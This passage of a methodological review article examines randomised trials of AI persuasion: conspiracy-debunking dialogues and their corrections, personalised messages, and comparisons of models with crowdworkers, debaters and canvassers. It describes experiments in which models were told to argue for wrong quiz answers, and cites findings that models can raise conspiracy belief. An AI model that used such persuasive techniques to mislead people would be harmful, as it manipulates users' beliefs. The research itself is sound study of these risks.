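The corrected samples total 2,094 people, of whom 2,044 gave a rating both before and after the conversation. The new files also document how the team chose among repeated attempts by the same participant and how it screened out test records. In another mismatch, the article described robust standard errors, which allow for some groups giving more scattered answers than others, but the original code computed ordinary ones. The correction keeps the ordinary ones, a choice that affects the confidence intervals but not the estimates.

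The authors told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. They posted their summary table and a detailed list of the changes in a separate archive on Zenodo, a research repository. The effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points given above are the originally published figures.

If the correction only removed records, the second study lost 207 of its 1,553, or 13%. Even if the effect had been twice as large among those 207 people as among everyone else, removing them would lower the estimate from 12.3 to about 10.9 points. Removing them could just as well raise the estimate, because people who rated an inaccurate summary of their belief had less reason to change that rating.

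So far only the authors have recomputed the results. Others can now do so too, because the Zenodo archive contains the code, the survey files needed to rebuild the dataset, and the cached model results. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that journals should rerun the analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting a paper. That check would probably have caught these ordinary errors.

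### The closest repeats

Costello and colleagues had already repeated the experiment in 2024 with participants from Lucid, which supplies survey respondents who mostly answer commercial questionnaires and tend to be less attentive. The effect in this sample was 11.0 points.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two later experiments on Connect. The first used GPT-4 and compared the original conversation with seven variants of it. An early version of the paper reported 1,297 participants, and the November 2026 version reports 1,290. With the original conversation, belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. This is about 14% of the starting level, compared with 21% and 19% in the original studies. The experiment had no neutral control group, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean.

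The second experiment had 903 participants and a control group, and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1.4 points after the neutral one. The persuasion effect was 13.1 points after adjustment for participants' first ratings. About 5% of people left during the persuasive conversation and 2% during the neutral one. When the team counted the beliefs of everyone who left as unchanged, the effect was still 12.5 points.

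That makes four estimates from trials with a control group, all on the same 100-point scale.

| Trial | Effect in points (95% interval) | Published effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first study | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 1.15 |
| Original, second study | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) | 0.79 |
| Lucid repeat | 11.0 (5.9 to 16.1) | 0.53 |
| *Just the Facts*, second study | 13.1 (9.7 to 16.5) | 0.88 |

Weighted by precision, the three later estimates average 12.4 points, about a quarter less than the first. Effects fell by more in the large replication projects, roughly half, and a smaller drop is to be expected here because the original trial had several hundred people and a large effect. The three later estimates are close to each other, although they come from two platforms and from models released years apart.

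The effects in the standard-deviation column are less stable than the effects in points. In points, the Lucid effect is 65% of the first result, but in standard deviations it is only 46%, because the Lucid figures imply a standard deviation of about 21 points and the first study's imply about 15. The standard deviation also changes within a trial, because some people's ratings drop a long way after the chat while others' stay the same. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation of ratings in the original version was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, so the same 10.9-point drop is 0.70 SD by the first measure and 0.44 SD by the second. The team divided by the average of the two and reported 0.54. Points are therefore the better unit for comparing debunking trials where possible.

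Both experiments were preregistered, but all the analyses in the paper other than the registered regressions are post hoc. The team added a second wave of participants to the first experiment after seeing the first wave's results, which it used to decide how many more people it needed. It explained that fewer participants than expected had named a genuine conspiracy theory. It also left out two registered groups that had talked to other models, Llama 3 and Llama 2, after running them only as a pilot.

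The screening rules also still vary. The second experiment excluded 88 people who said the model had summarised their belief inaccurately, while the first kept such people. Because the exclusion happened before random assignment, it does not bias the comparison between groups, but it changes the population the estimate applies to.

### Other topics, other messengers

Further experiments changed the conversation or the kind of belief. Esther Boissin and colleagues' *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people, some of whom were told that they were talking to a human expert and others that they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine they consider neutral. The team explained in an earlier version, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs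 even when presented as a human expert*, that some participants discussed a conspiracy theory and others discussed another kind of unfounded belief.

Beliefs tied to prejudice or party might be harder to shift. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argue against it. According to a summary published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, belief fell substantially compared with two control conditions. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

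For *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Shaye-Ann Hopkins and colleagues ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans, recruited from Lucid, who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its facts to the participant's claim, and another tailored its appeal to the participant's values. Both reduced belief compared with a neutral conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The comparison with the plain statement is more informative, because participants who read the statement also knew which answer the researchers considered correct. The effects of the two chatbot versions did not differ significantly.

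Two experiments tested new conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the first days after the Trump shooting, almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman, so a model had few established facts to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations still lowered belief after both events. The first experiment had 789 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper, and only the second was preregistered. The paper also offers suggestive evidence that the conversations affected how people later judged related events.

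### Which repeats are independent?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored the antisemitism and election studies and the Boissin experiment. Their own list in *Human-AI dialogue research* also includes the work on emerging theories. News coverage can obscure this overlap. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) presented DebunkBot as new in December 2026, although the team had put it online in 2024.

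Nyhan and his students ran the two independent experiments at Dartmouth. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that they had reproduced the paper's results, but the report gives no sample size, model or effect. A dash in the table below marks missing information.

| Study | Participants | Model | Preregistered | Result | Original authors involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just the Facts*, first | 1,290, Connect | GPT-4 | Yes | 10.9-point drop, no neutral control | Yes |
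| *Just the Facts*, second | 903, Connect | GPT-5.2 | Yes | 13.1 points against control | Yes |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 | – | Yes | Similar drop with "AI" and "human" label | Yes |
| Rabb and colleagues | 1,224 US adults | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Lower belief than in two control groups | Yes |
| *Dialogues on Democracy*, two experiments | 1,802 Republicans, Lucid | – | – | Lower belief than in two control groups | Yes |
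| Emerging theories, Trump | 789 US adults | – | No | Lower belief | Yes |
| Emerging theories, Kirk | – | – | Yes | Lower belief | Yes |
| Dartmouth, two experiments | – | – | – | Reproduced, according to Nyhan | No |

Repeats by the same team are evidence against a chance result, because each one recruits new people. They cannot rule out a fault that all the studies share. *Just the Facts* used much the same survey procedure as the original and a similar method of having a model decide which answers count as conspiracy theories. If something in that procedure exaggerated the effect, it would do so in every study that used it. A full report of the Dartmouth experiments would therefore add more than another trial of the same size by the original team.

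### The pooled estimate

Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg run the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. They released the first version of its report in November 2026. Velez and colleagues quote the review's average effect for AI conversations about conspiracy theories, a reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

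This is well below the 1.15 and 0.79 SD of the original studies, but the gap may not all be shrinkage, because the size of 0.45 SD in points depends on which standard deviation the Observatory used. With the figures from *Just the Facts*, dividing by the wider spread of ratings after the conversation would make its average about 11 points, close to what the later trials found. Dividing by the narrower spread before the conversation would make it about 7 points, only about half of what those trials found.

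The quoted average comes without a prediction interval. If most of the nine trials come from one team, pooling them does not make the evidence more independent. The three reviewers are not on that team, but all three have co-written a persuasion paper with Rand.

### Would people soften without the arguments?

People who have to explain a belief sometimes notice how little they know about it. Participants in these studies write out their theory and their evidence, so perhaps doing this weakens their belief and researchers mistakenly attribute the change to the model.

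The original design deals with the simplest version of this objection. Both groups explained their theory before the first rating, so any softening caused by explaining had already happened. *Just the Facts* tested the order directly by having one group of 137 people give their first rating before they described their evidence. Their first ratings averaged 82.5, compared with 80.5 under the usual order, and the conversation then reduced the average by 10.3 points, almost the same as the usual 10.9.

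A neutral control group does not rule out a second version of the objection. Treated participants spent eight minutes thinking about their theory, while the controls talked about cats and dogs. Continued reflection or politeness towards the researchers could explain part of the difference between the groups.

The best evidence on this comes from the 129 people in the "No Facts" condition of the same experiment. The model told them that their theory was false and tried to persuade them without evidence or reasoned argument. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. These participants also spent a whole conversation on their theory with a model that openly disagreed with them, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the usual drop.

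Reflection, politeness and regression to the mean together should therefore explain no more than about a third of the effect. The true share could be higher, since emotional appeals may have annoyed some people and offset part of the drop in belief. But if participants had mainly been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, belief should have dropped about as much without the facts.

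Another worry is that the sentence people rate often contains their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that they rejected a particular detail, not the theory. When the model left such details out of the sentence, belief fell by 13.3 points, no less than before. Costello and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that, for 303 people whose theory closely matched an item on a standard questionnaire, the effect on that fixed item was 12.0 points.

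The remaining variants in *Just the Facts* made little visible difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, by 11.9 when the survey presented the exchange as a debate, and by 11.6 when the model was told to inform, not persuade. It fell by 13.8 points when replies were half the usual length. None of these results differs reliably from 10.9, but the groups were small. Each comparison had 80% power only for differences of 6 to 7 points or more, so the study could have missed a variant that reduced the effect by a third.

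In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the arguments, whether or not conversation adds to it. The arguments need not be good ones, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

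### Do the most committed believers move?

In 2024, Costello and colleagues asked people how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, and found smaller effects among those who rated it as more important. At the highest level of importance, the effect was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average drop of 12 points.

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 points among everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that importance did not reliably change the effect. But with about 540 people in the comparison, the experiment had at best a 30% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and the gap was in the same direction as in the 2024 study. The most plausible reading of both studies is that the dialogues persuade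 committed believers, but less than they persuade others.

Social support for the belief shows a similar pattern. Among the quarter of participants who said most of the people close to them shared their theory, the effect was 7.3 points, clearly above zero but lower than the average of 13.1. Again, the trend across the whole sample was not significant.

Hopkins and colleagues reported the opposite for election denial, where belief fell most among the strongest deniers. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern without any persuasion, so the result counts against the objection only if their belief fell more than that of equally strong deniers in the control group.

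Trust in AI is the best-supported moderator. Pooling three experiments with 2,594 participants, *Just the Facts* found that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Moderators found in a single experiment can easily mislead. In the second experiment, the effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men (p = 0.003), but the first experiment and both original studies showed no such difference.

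None of these subgroups includes people who would never join a paid survey. Participants in *Just the Facts* did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so they had not chosen to have their beliefs challenged. But they were volunteers for online research, and they were more educated and less religious than Americans overall.

The public version of DebunkBot attracts different people from those in the studies, but not the people the studies lacked. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the website, which had more than 30,000 visitors in its first months. The subtitle describes the analysis as a replication, but it does not recompute the published results and has no control group. Of the visitors whose data Dollman could use, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. Some did not believe the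 theory to begin with, including the 6% who rated it at 0 both before and after. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9%, was 100 both times.

These visitors were mostly Democrats with university degrees, and about a third of respondents refused to let researchers use their answers. Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. Costello and colleagues raised the same problem in 2024, when they noted that people active in conspiracy groups or events remained untested. For their later experiments, they and their co-authors went back to Connect and Lucid.

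## Two comparisons that changed between studies: personalised messages, and AI against humans

Costello and colleagues compared their debunking dialogues with chats about pets and firefighters, and every repeat found an effect in the same direction. Results have been less consistent for two questions that compare one persuasive treatment with another. Studies disagree on whether a model persuades better when it knows something about the person it is talking to, and on whether it persuades better than a human. Published answers to both range from a clear yes to no difference.

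Some of this disagreement was predictable, because the difference between two treatments is usually much smaller than the effect of either. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, where ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and personalising it adds 1 point. A trial that doesn't adjust for first ratings needs about 100 people per group to have 80% power to detect the effect of the conversation, and about 10,000 per group to detect the extra point from personalising it. Adjusting for first ratings lowers both numbers, but the second is still about 100 times the first.

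The size of a difference also depends on what the treatment is compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, earlier titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*) found that AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary crowdworkers and 4.6 over champion debaters. Two teams could therefore measure the effect of the same AI without error and still report leads that differ by almost half, if one compared it with crowdworkers and the other with debaters.

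### The case for personalisation

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific for ten-minute debates on propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned each person a side at random and paired them with either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent also saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's instructions were to "astutely use this information" to persuade. Topics were divided into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

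Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal information about the participant raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side by 81.2% compared with a human who lacked that information (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the information, GPT-4's estimated increase over the same human baseline was 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%). Human opponents who received the six personal facts were no more persuasive than those who did not.

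The paper's abstract also gives the first result as a win rate, with personalised GPT-4 more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This is the same odds ratio converted to a percentage (1.81 ÷ 2.81), and it excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

The effect of personalisation has to be measured by comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data, rather than by comparing either version with humans. Each version took part in 150 debates. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04) and concluded that the personalised version strongly outperformed the other. In their *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, they attributed this result to a calculation error. With the right reference group, personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07), and they withdrew the conclusion. The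 error remained uncorrected for more than 15 months, although the data and code had been public.

Moving from 0.04 to 0.07 changes the evidence only slightly, and the comparison would have been weak either way. Judging from the width of the interval, the study had 80% power only if personalisation raised the odds by about 84%, which is more than personalised GPT-4's entire advantage over humans.

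Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used "personalised" in another sense. They had ChatGPT write messages to match a person's psychological profile, such as their personality, and found these messages significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise found that political ads matched to personality did better. Their first two studies, with 440 and 804 people, measured how persuasive people thought the ad was, not whether it changed their minds.

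### The case against

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured attitudes in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They fed participants' answers into GPT-4 during the survey, and it wrote thousands of separate messages of about 200 words on four policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their demographic and political attributes, some read one tailored to attributes they did not have, and some read the best message GPT-4 could write without any information about them.

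Compared with a control group, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20. The difference was not significant (P = 0.226), and the interval for the gain from tailoring, calculated from that P value, is roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the generic message was significantly better. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added only 0.13 points (P = 0.20).

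The incorrectly tailored messages moved opinion by 3.12 points. Correct tailoring therefore seems slightly more persuasive than incorrect tailoring and slightly less persuasive than no tailoring, although neither difference is significant overall. Both differences were significant on NATO, where correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points, incorrectly tailored ones by 0.96 and the generic message by 8.37. A study that compared only correct with incorrect tailoring would have reported a large benefit from personalisation on that issue, even though a campaign would have persuaded people more with the generic message.

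In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments through CloudResearch, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on schools (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, using either a generic message, a message tailored to their survey answers, a six-turn persuasive conversation or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation clearly beat the generic message.

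The team calculated that each study could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points. That is small in absolute terms but around half of the whole effect. If tailoring had made a message a third more effective, raising its effect from 3 points to 4, the studies would probably have missed it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest test of personalisation, from 2025 trials that used both prompting and extra training to personalise conversations. The gains in persuasion were under one point, compared with an average effect of 9.4 points.

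| Study | People | What "personalised" meant | Outcome | Personalised compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 150 debates per version of GPT-4 | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | Odds 48.7% higher (−2.9% to 127.6%) |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 in seven sub-studies | Match to psychological profile | Influence of a message | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues | 440 and 804 in the first two studies | Match to personality | Perceived persuasiveness of an ad | Higher |
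| Hackenburg and Margetts | Thousands, on Prolific | One to nine attributes | Attitude after a message | 1.4 points lower (about −3.6 to 0.8) |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 | Traits and views from the survey | Attitude after a message | No clear difference |
| *Levers*, 2025 | 76,977 across all its trials | Prompting or training with personal data | Attitude after a conversation | Less than 1 point higher |

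### Noise or definition?

Noise explains most of the conflict between results on personalisation based on demographic and political facts. Salvi and colleagues fitted a linear model in which personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9% of the scale's length. If the odds convert in proportion, personalising GPT-4 added about 6 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from just below zero to about 12. That estimate is 1.7 standard errors above a gain of half a point, so if the true gain were half a point, a small study could easily have produced the estimate by chance.

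By this conversion, an estimate in a study the size of the original had to exceed about 6.5 points to reach significance. If the true gain was 1 point, any significant result would have overstated it more than sixfold.

The gap between the debates and the static messages of Hackenburg and Margetts is 2.1 standard errors on the same rough conversion, so chance is a less plausible explanation here. But the two studies differ in several other ways. In the debates, people spent ten minutes arguing for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to end up closer to that side than they began. The study therefore partly measured how well an opponent stopped people from persuading themselves.

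There is little sign that GPT-4 chose different arguments when it was given information about its audience. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument of each text in a sentence, and found that the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, although the wording differed. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between their two versions of GPT-4 and suspected that any advantage from personalisation came from the issues raised. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented demographic groups inaccurately or stereotypically, so that messages tailored to "a Democrat aged 50" did not suit the actual person.

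The results on psychological profiles conflict with the others mainly because they measure how persuasive people think a message is, rather than whether it changes their attitudes. A person may recognise a message as written for someone like them without being moved by it. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, even though it changed their own attitudes no more than a generic message did. Perceived persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence that personalisation changes minds.

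Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that the null result did not show that AI cannot personalise effectively. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and repeated that their estimate might be a lower bound because they had tested one model with one kind of prompt. The later *Levers* trials make that less likely for demographic data, since they used newer models and still found very little effect from personalisation.

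None of these tests rules out a benefit from answering a person's own stated reasons, as the model does in the conspiracy dialogues. This is also personalisation, and probably a more useful kind than knowing someone's age. But even a "generic" chatbot does it once the participant types an objection, so experiments that compare chatbots with and without a demographic profile have it in both groups and don't measure its effect.

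### Claude, DeepSeek and the paid persuaders

Comparisons between AI and humans have the same two problems, small differences and changing comparison groups. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for results to try to make the human side stronger. Their paper is titled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Its first version, with Schoenegger as first author, had a more confident title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

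In the first study, 888 Prolific participants took a ten-question quiz with two answer options per question and earned money for correct answers. Of the participants, 180 worked alone, and the others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned bonuses when the quiz taker complied. A persuader with no influence would get about 50% compliance, since half the assignments were truthful and half deceptive.

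People followed humans 59.9% of the time and Claude 67.5%, a lead of 7.6 points for Claude (4.7 to 10.6). Claude led by 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong answer and by 3.5 when arguing for the right one. The lead for right answers had less room to grow, because people already followed truthful humans 85% of the time.

The later version added a study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. That study had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, on the two types of question shared by both studies. DeepSeek's overall lead of 3.2 points was not significant (p = 0.073), but its 6.5-point lead on deceptive questions was significant. The implied interval for the overall lead runs from about −0.3 to 6.7 points, so DeepSeek may have been no better than the humans or almost as far ahead as Claude was. Because people were not randomly assigned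 to the two studies, differences between the two groups of quiz takers could also have affected the result.

The added analyses also show that the models' lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz, so its size depends on when it is measured. Claude began about 13 points ahead on the first question and lost roughly a point with each later question, leaving a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead fell from about 7 points to almost none by the end, while the human persuaders held steady. In a one-question quiz, Claude's lead would have been more than one and a half times the published average. In a twenty-question quiz, it would have been less than half that average if the decline had continued at the same rate.

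People seem to have learned to distrust the AI after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This analysis was exploratory, and people who catch one false argument may be better at quizzes, but that would not explain why compliance fell significantly only with AI. Most other trials measure a single conversation in which the participant cannot find out whether the model was right, so they would miss this effect.

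### What seven studies could support

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues was the main source for the view that AI and humans are equally persuasive. The team searched for direct comparisons published up to May 2025 and found 11 with a suitable design. Four lacked the statistics needed to compute an effect, even after the team wrote to the researchers. The other seven provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants, and the pooled difference was 0.02 SD in favour of AI (−0.05 to 0.09).

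This narrow interval is for the average of 12 estimates that varied widely. If the estimates were about equally precise, the published figures, including the I² of 76%, imply that the true difference between AI and humans varies across settings with a standard deviation of about 0.11 SD. The prediction interval for a new study would then run from roughly −0.23 to 0.27 SD. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the upper end is an AI lead of almost 7 points. So although the average was close to zero, the data did not rule out a substantial AI lead in a particular setting.

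Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, gave p = 0.018. Such a difference can arise when small studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished. A second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, estimated that none were. With only 12 estimates, neither check is very informative.

Hölbling and colleagues then tried to explain the variation between studies. The type of model, the topic and whether the AI sent one message or held a conversation were not significant predictors alone. Together, they accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversation appeared to help AI a great deal. But the combined regression estimates six coefficients from 12 data points. An ordinary regression with that many coefficients and data points would explain about 45% of the variance on average even if the data were random. The combined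 regression also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests overfitting, a problem the team warns about.

The coding is also inconsistent. The dataset description lists seven single-message estimates and five conversational ones, but the test of the difference between them uses eight and four. With only twelve estimates, moving one between groups could change the result.

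Across the seven studies, AI had no consistent lead over humans up to early 2025. The results varied, and the studies don't establish why. Seven of the 12 estimates concerned a single written message, and five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. One paper, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied almost half of all the participants.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. The first three covered ten British policy positions. Participants talked by text with a human or one of several recent models, without knowing which.

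The human persuaders were much stronger than in earlier work. They included 132 ordinary crowdworkers, another 87 who had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a later study, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The third study used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

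| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat, in points | AI lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's lead over uncoached debaters is 4.6 points when the analysis pools AI conversations from all three studies, but 6.0 when it uses only those from the same study as the debaters. The table's figure for coached debaters, 4.1, also uses only same-study conversations, so coaching appears to have narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1. The debaters' improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

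AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who initially favoured it (3.7 points at the 75th). AI's advantage was therefore consistent within these studies, but it could be half as large in a repeat with other issues or an audience more in favour of the position.

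AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared in conversations where the team limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words per message with a wait of 92 seconds. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The restricted AI tied with the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

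It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but this is only a correlation between group averages. The restriction was randomised, but it changed length and speed together, so no one can tell which mattered more.

The chat interface probably helped the AI too. Humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages, but also stopped a debater with eight hours of notes from using those notes quickly. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might do better.

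In the fourth study, 18 canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and so did Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1). The popular summary that AI was about three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

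### From parity to an AI lead

The earlier finding that AI and humans were similarly persuasive was partly due to imprecise measurement. Salvi and colleagues described GPT-4 without personal information and human debaters as performing similarly. On the same rough conversion as before, GPT-4 led by about 3 points, with an interval from −3 to 9. That interval also includes the 8.2-point AI lead over crowdworkers that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later found.

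The tasks also changed. A model's speed is no advantage when it writes only one short message, and most of the estimates in the meta-analysis came from such messages. Even in conversations, researchers sometimes limited the model's output without intending to test the effect of that limit. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and their human debaters wrote more than it did.

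| Comparison | Length of AI text | Length of human text | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and crowdworkers, debate | One or two sentences per stage | Longer than the AI's | Not significant |
| DeepSeek v3 and paid persuaders, quiz | 51 words per chat | 14 words per chat | 3.2 points, not significant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid persuaders, quiz | 70 words per chat | 14 words per chat | 7.6 points |
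| Recent models and elite debaters | 294 words per message | 54 words per message | 6.0 points |
| Restricted models and coached debaters | 55 words per message | 59 words per message | 0.0 points |

These comparisons also differ in many other ways, and only the restricted condition tests the effect of length and speed by random assignment. But the pattern fits the idea that AI is more persuasive when it can produce many more words than the human.

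Length doesn't fully explain the change, because the restricted AI tied with coached champions, not with ordinary people. It moved opinion by about 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for crowdworkers in the earlier study. These figures come from people in separate studies, but the 5-point gap suggests that recent models would still beat an average person at the same length and speed. Better models and prompts probably explain some of the change since 2023. *Levers* had already found that the most effective prompt was an instruction to rely on information, and the later study used it from the start.

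Explanations of AI's lead have replicated less well than the lead itself. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that this accounted for a small part of its advantage. Word count had no clear effect once they considered both factors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their models used fewer such words than the humans did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce AI's lead. Certainty may affect quiz answers and policy opinions differently, but so far only one research team's data support the certainty explanation.

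AI's lead over humans also fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI a lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The team had not preregistered this follow-up. In the donation study, the team detected no remaining effect of either AI or canvassers after four and a half months.

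No outside team has yet repeated the comparison with expert persuaders, and the main conversational studies share authors. Salvi was also a lead author of the quiz study, and Hewitt and Tappin worked on both that study and the study of debaters. Other researchers can recompute the debater study's results from public data and code, but they can't count the factual claims again because AISI lets the team share only 24 example transcripts.

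## Who takes part: crowdworkers, panels and registered voters

The trials of personalised messages, of AI against human persuaders and of dialogues about conspiracy theories mostly used crowdworkers. An unusual sample biases the estimated effect only if it is unusual in a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of the effect, and researchers can calculate the resulting error.

### When the mix of participants changes the estimate

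Divide a population into groups, and the average persuasion effect is the sum of each group's effect multiplied by its share:

average effect = Σ (share of group × effect in group)

Velez and colleagues ended their study with an overt conversation in which a chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income. It moved supporters of the policy by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. Leaving out the few neutral people, supporters made up about 65% of the sample and opponents 35%, so

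0.65 × 0.42 + 0.35 × 0.22 = 0.35 SD

which is close to the 0.36 SD that the team reported for everyone. In an electorate with the opposite split, the same conversation would move people by 0.29 SD on average. This is all that reweighting does. It keeps the effect measured in each group and replaces the sample's shares with the population's.

With two groups, the gap between two populations is a simple product:

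gap = difference in shares × difference in effects

The gap here is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06 SD. It disappears if either factor is zero, so a sample gives the right average if it has the right mix of people or if everyone responds about equally.

The average effect lies between the smallest and largest group effects, so if supporters and opponents respond as they did here, no mix of the two could produce an average above 0.42 SD.

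### What weighting cannot fix

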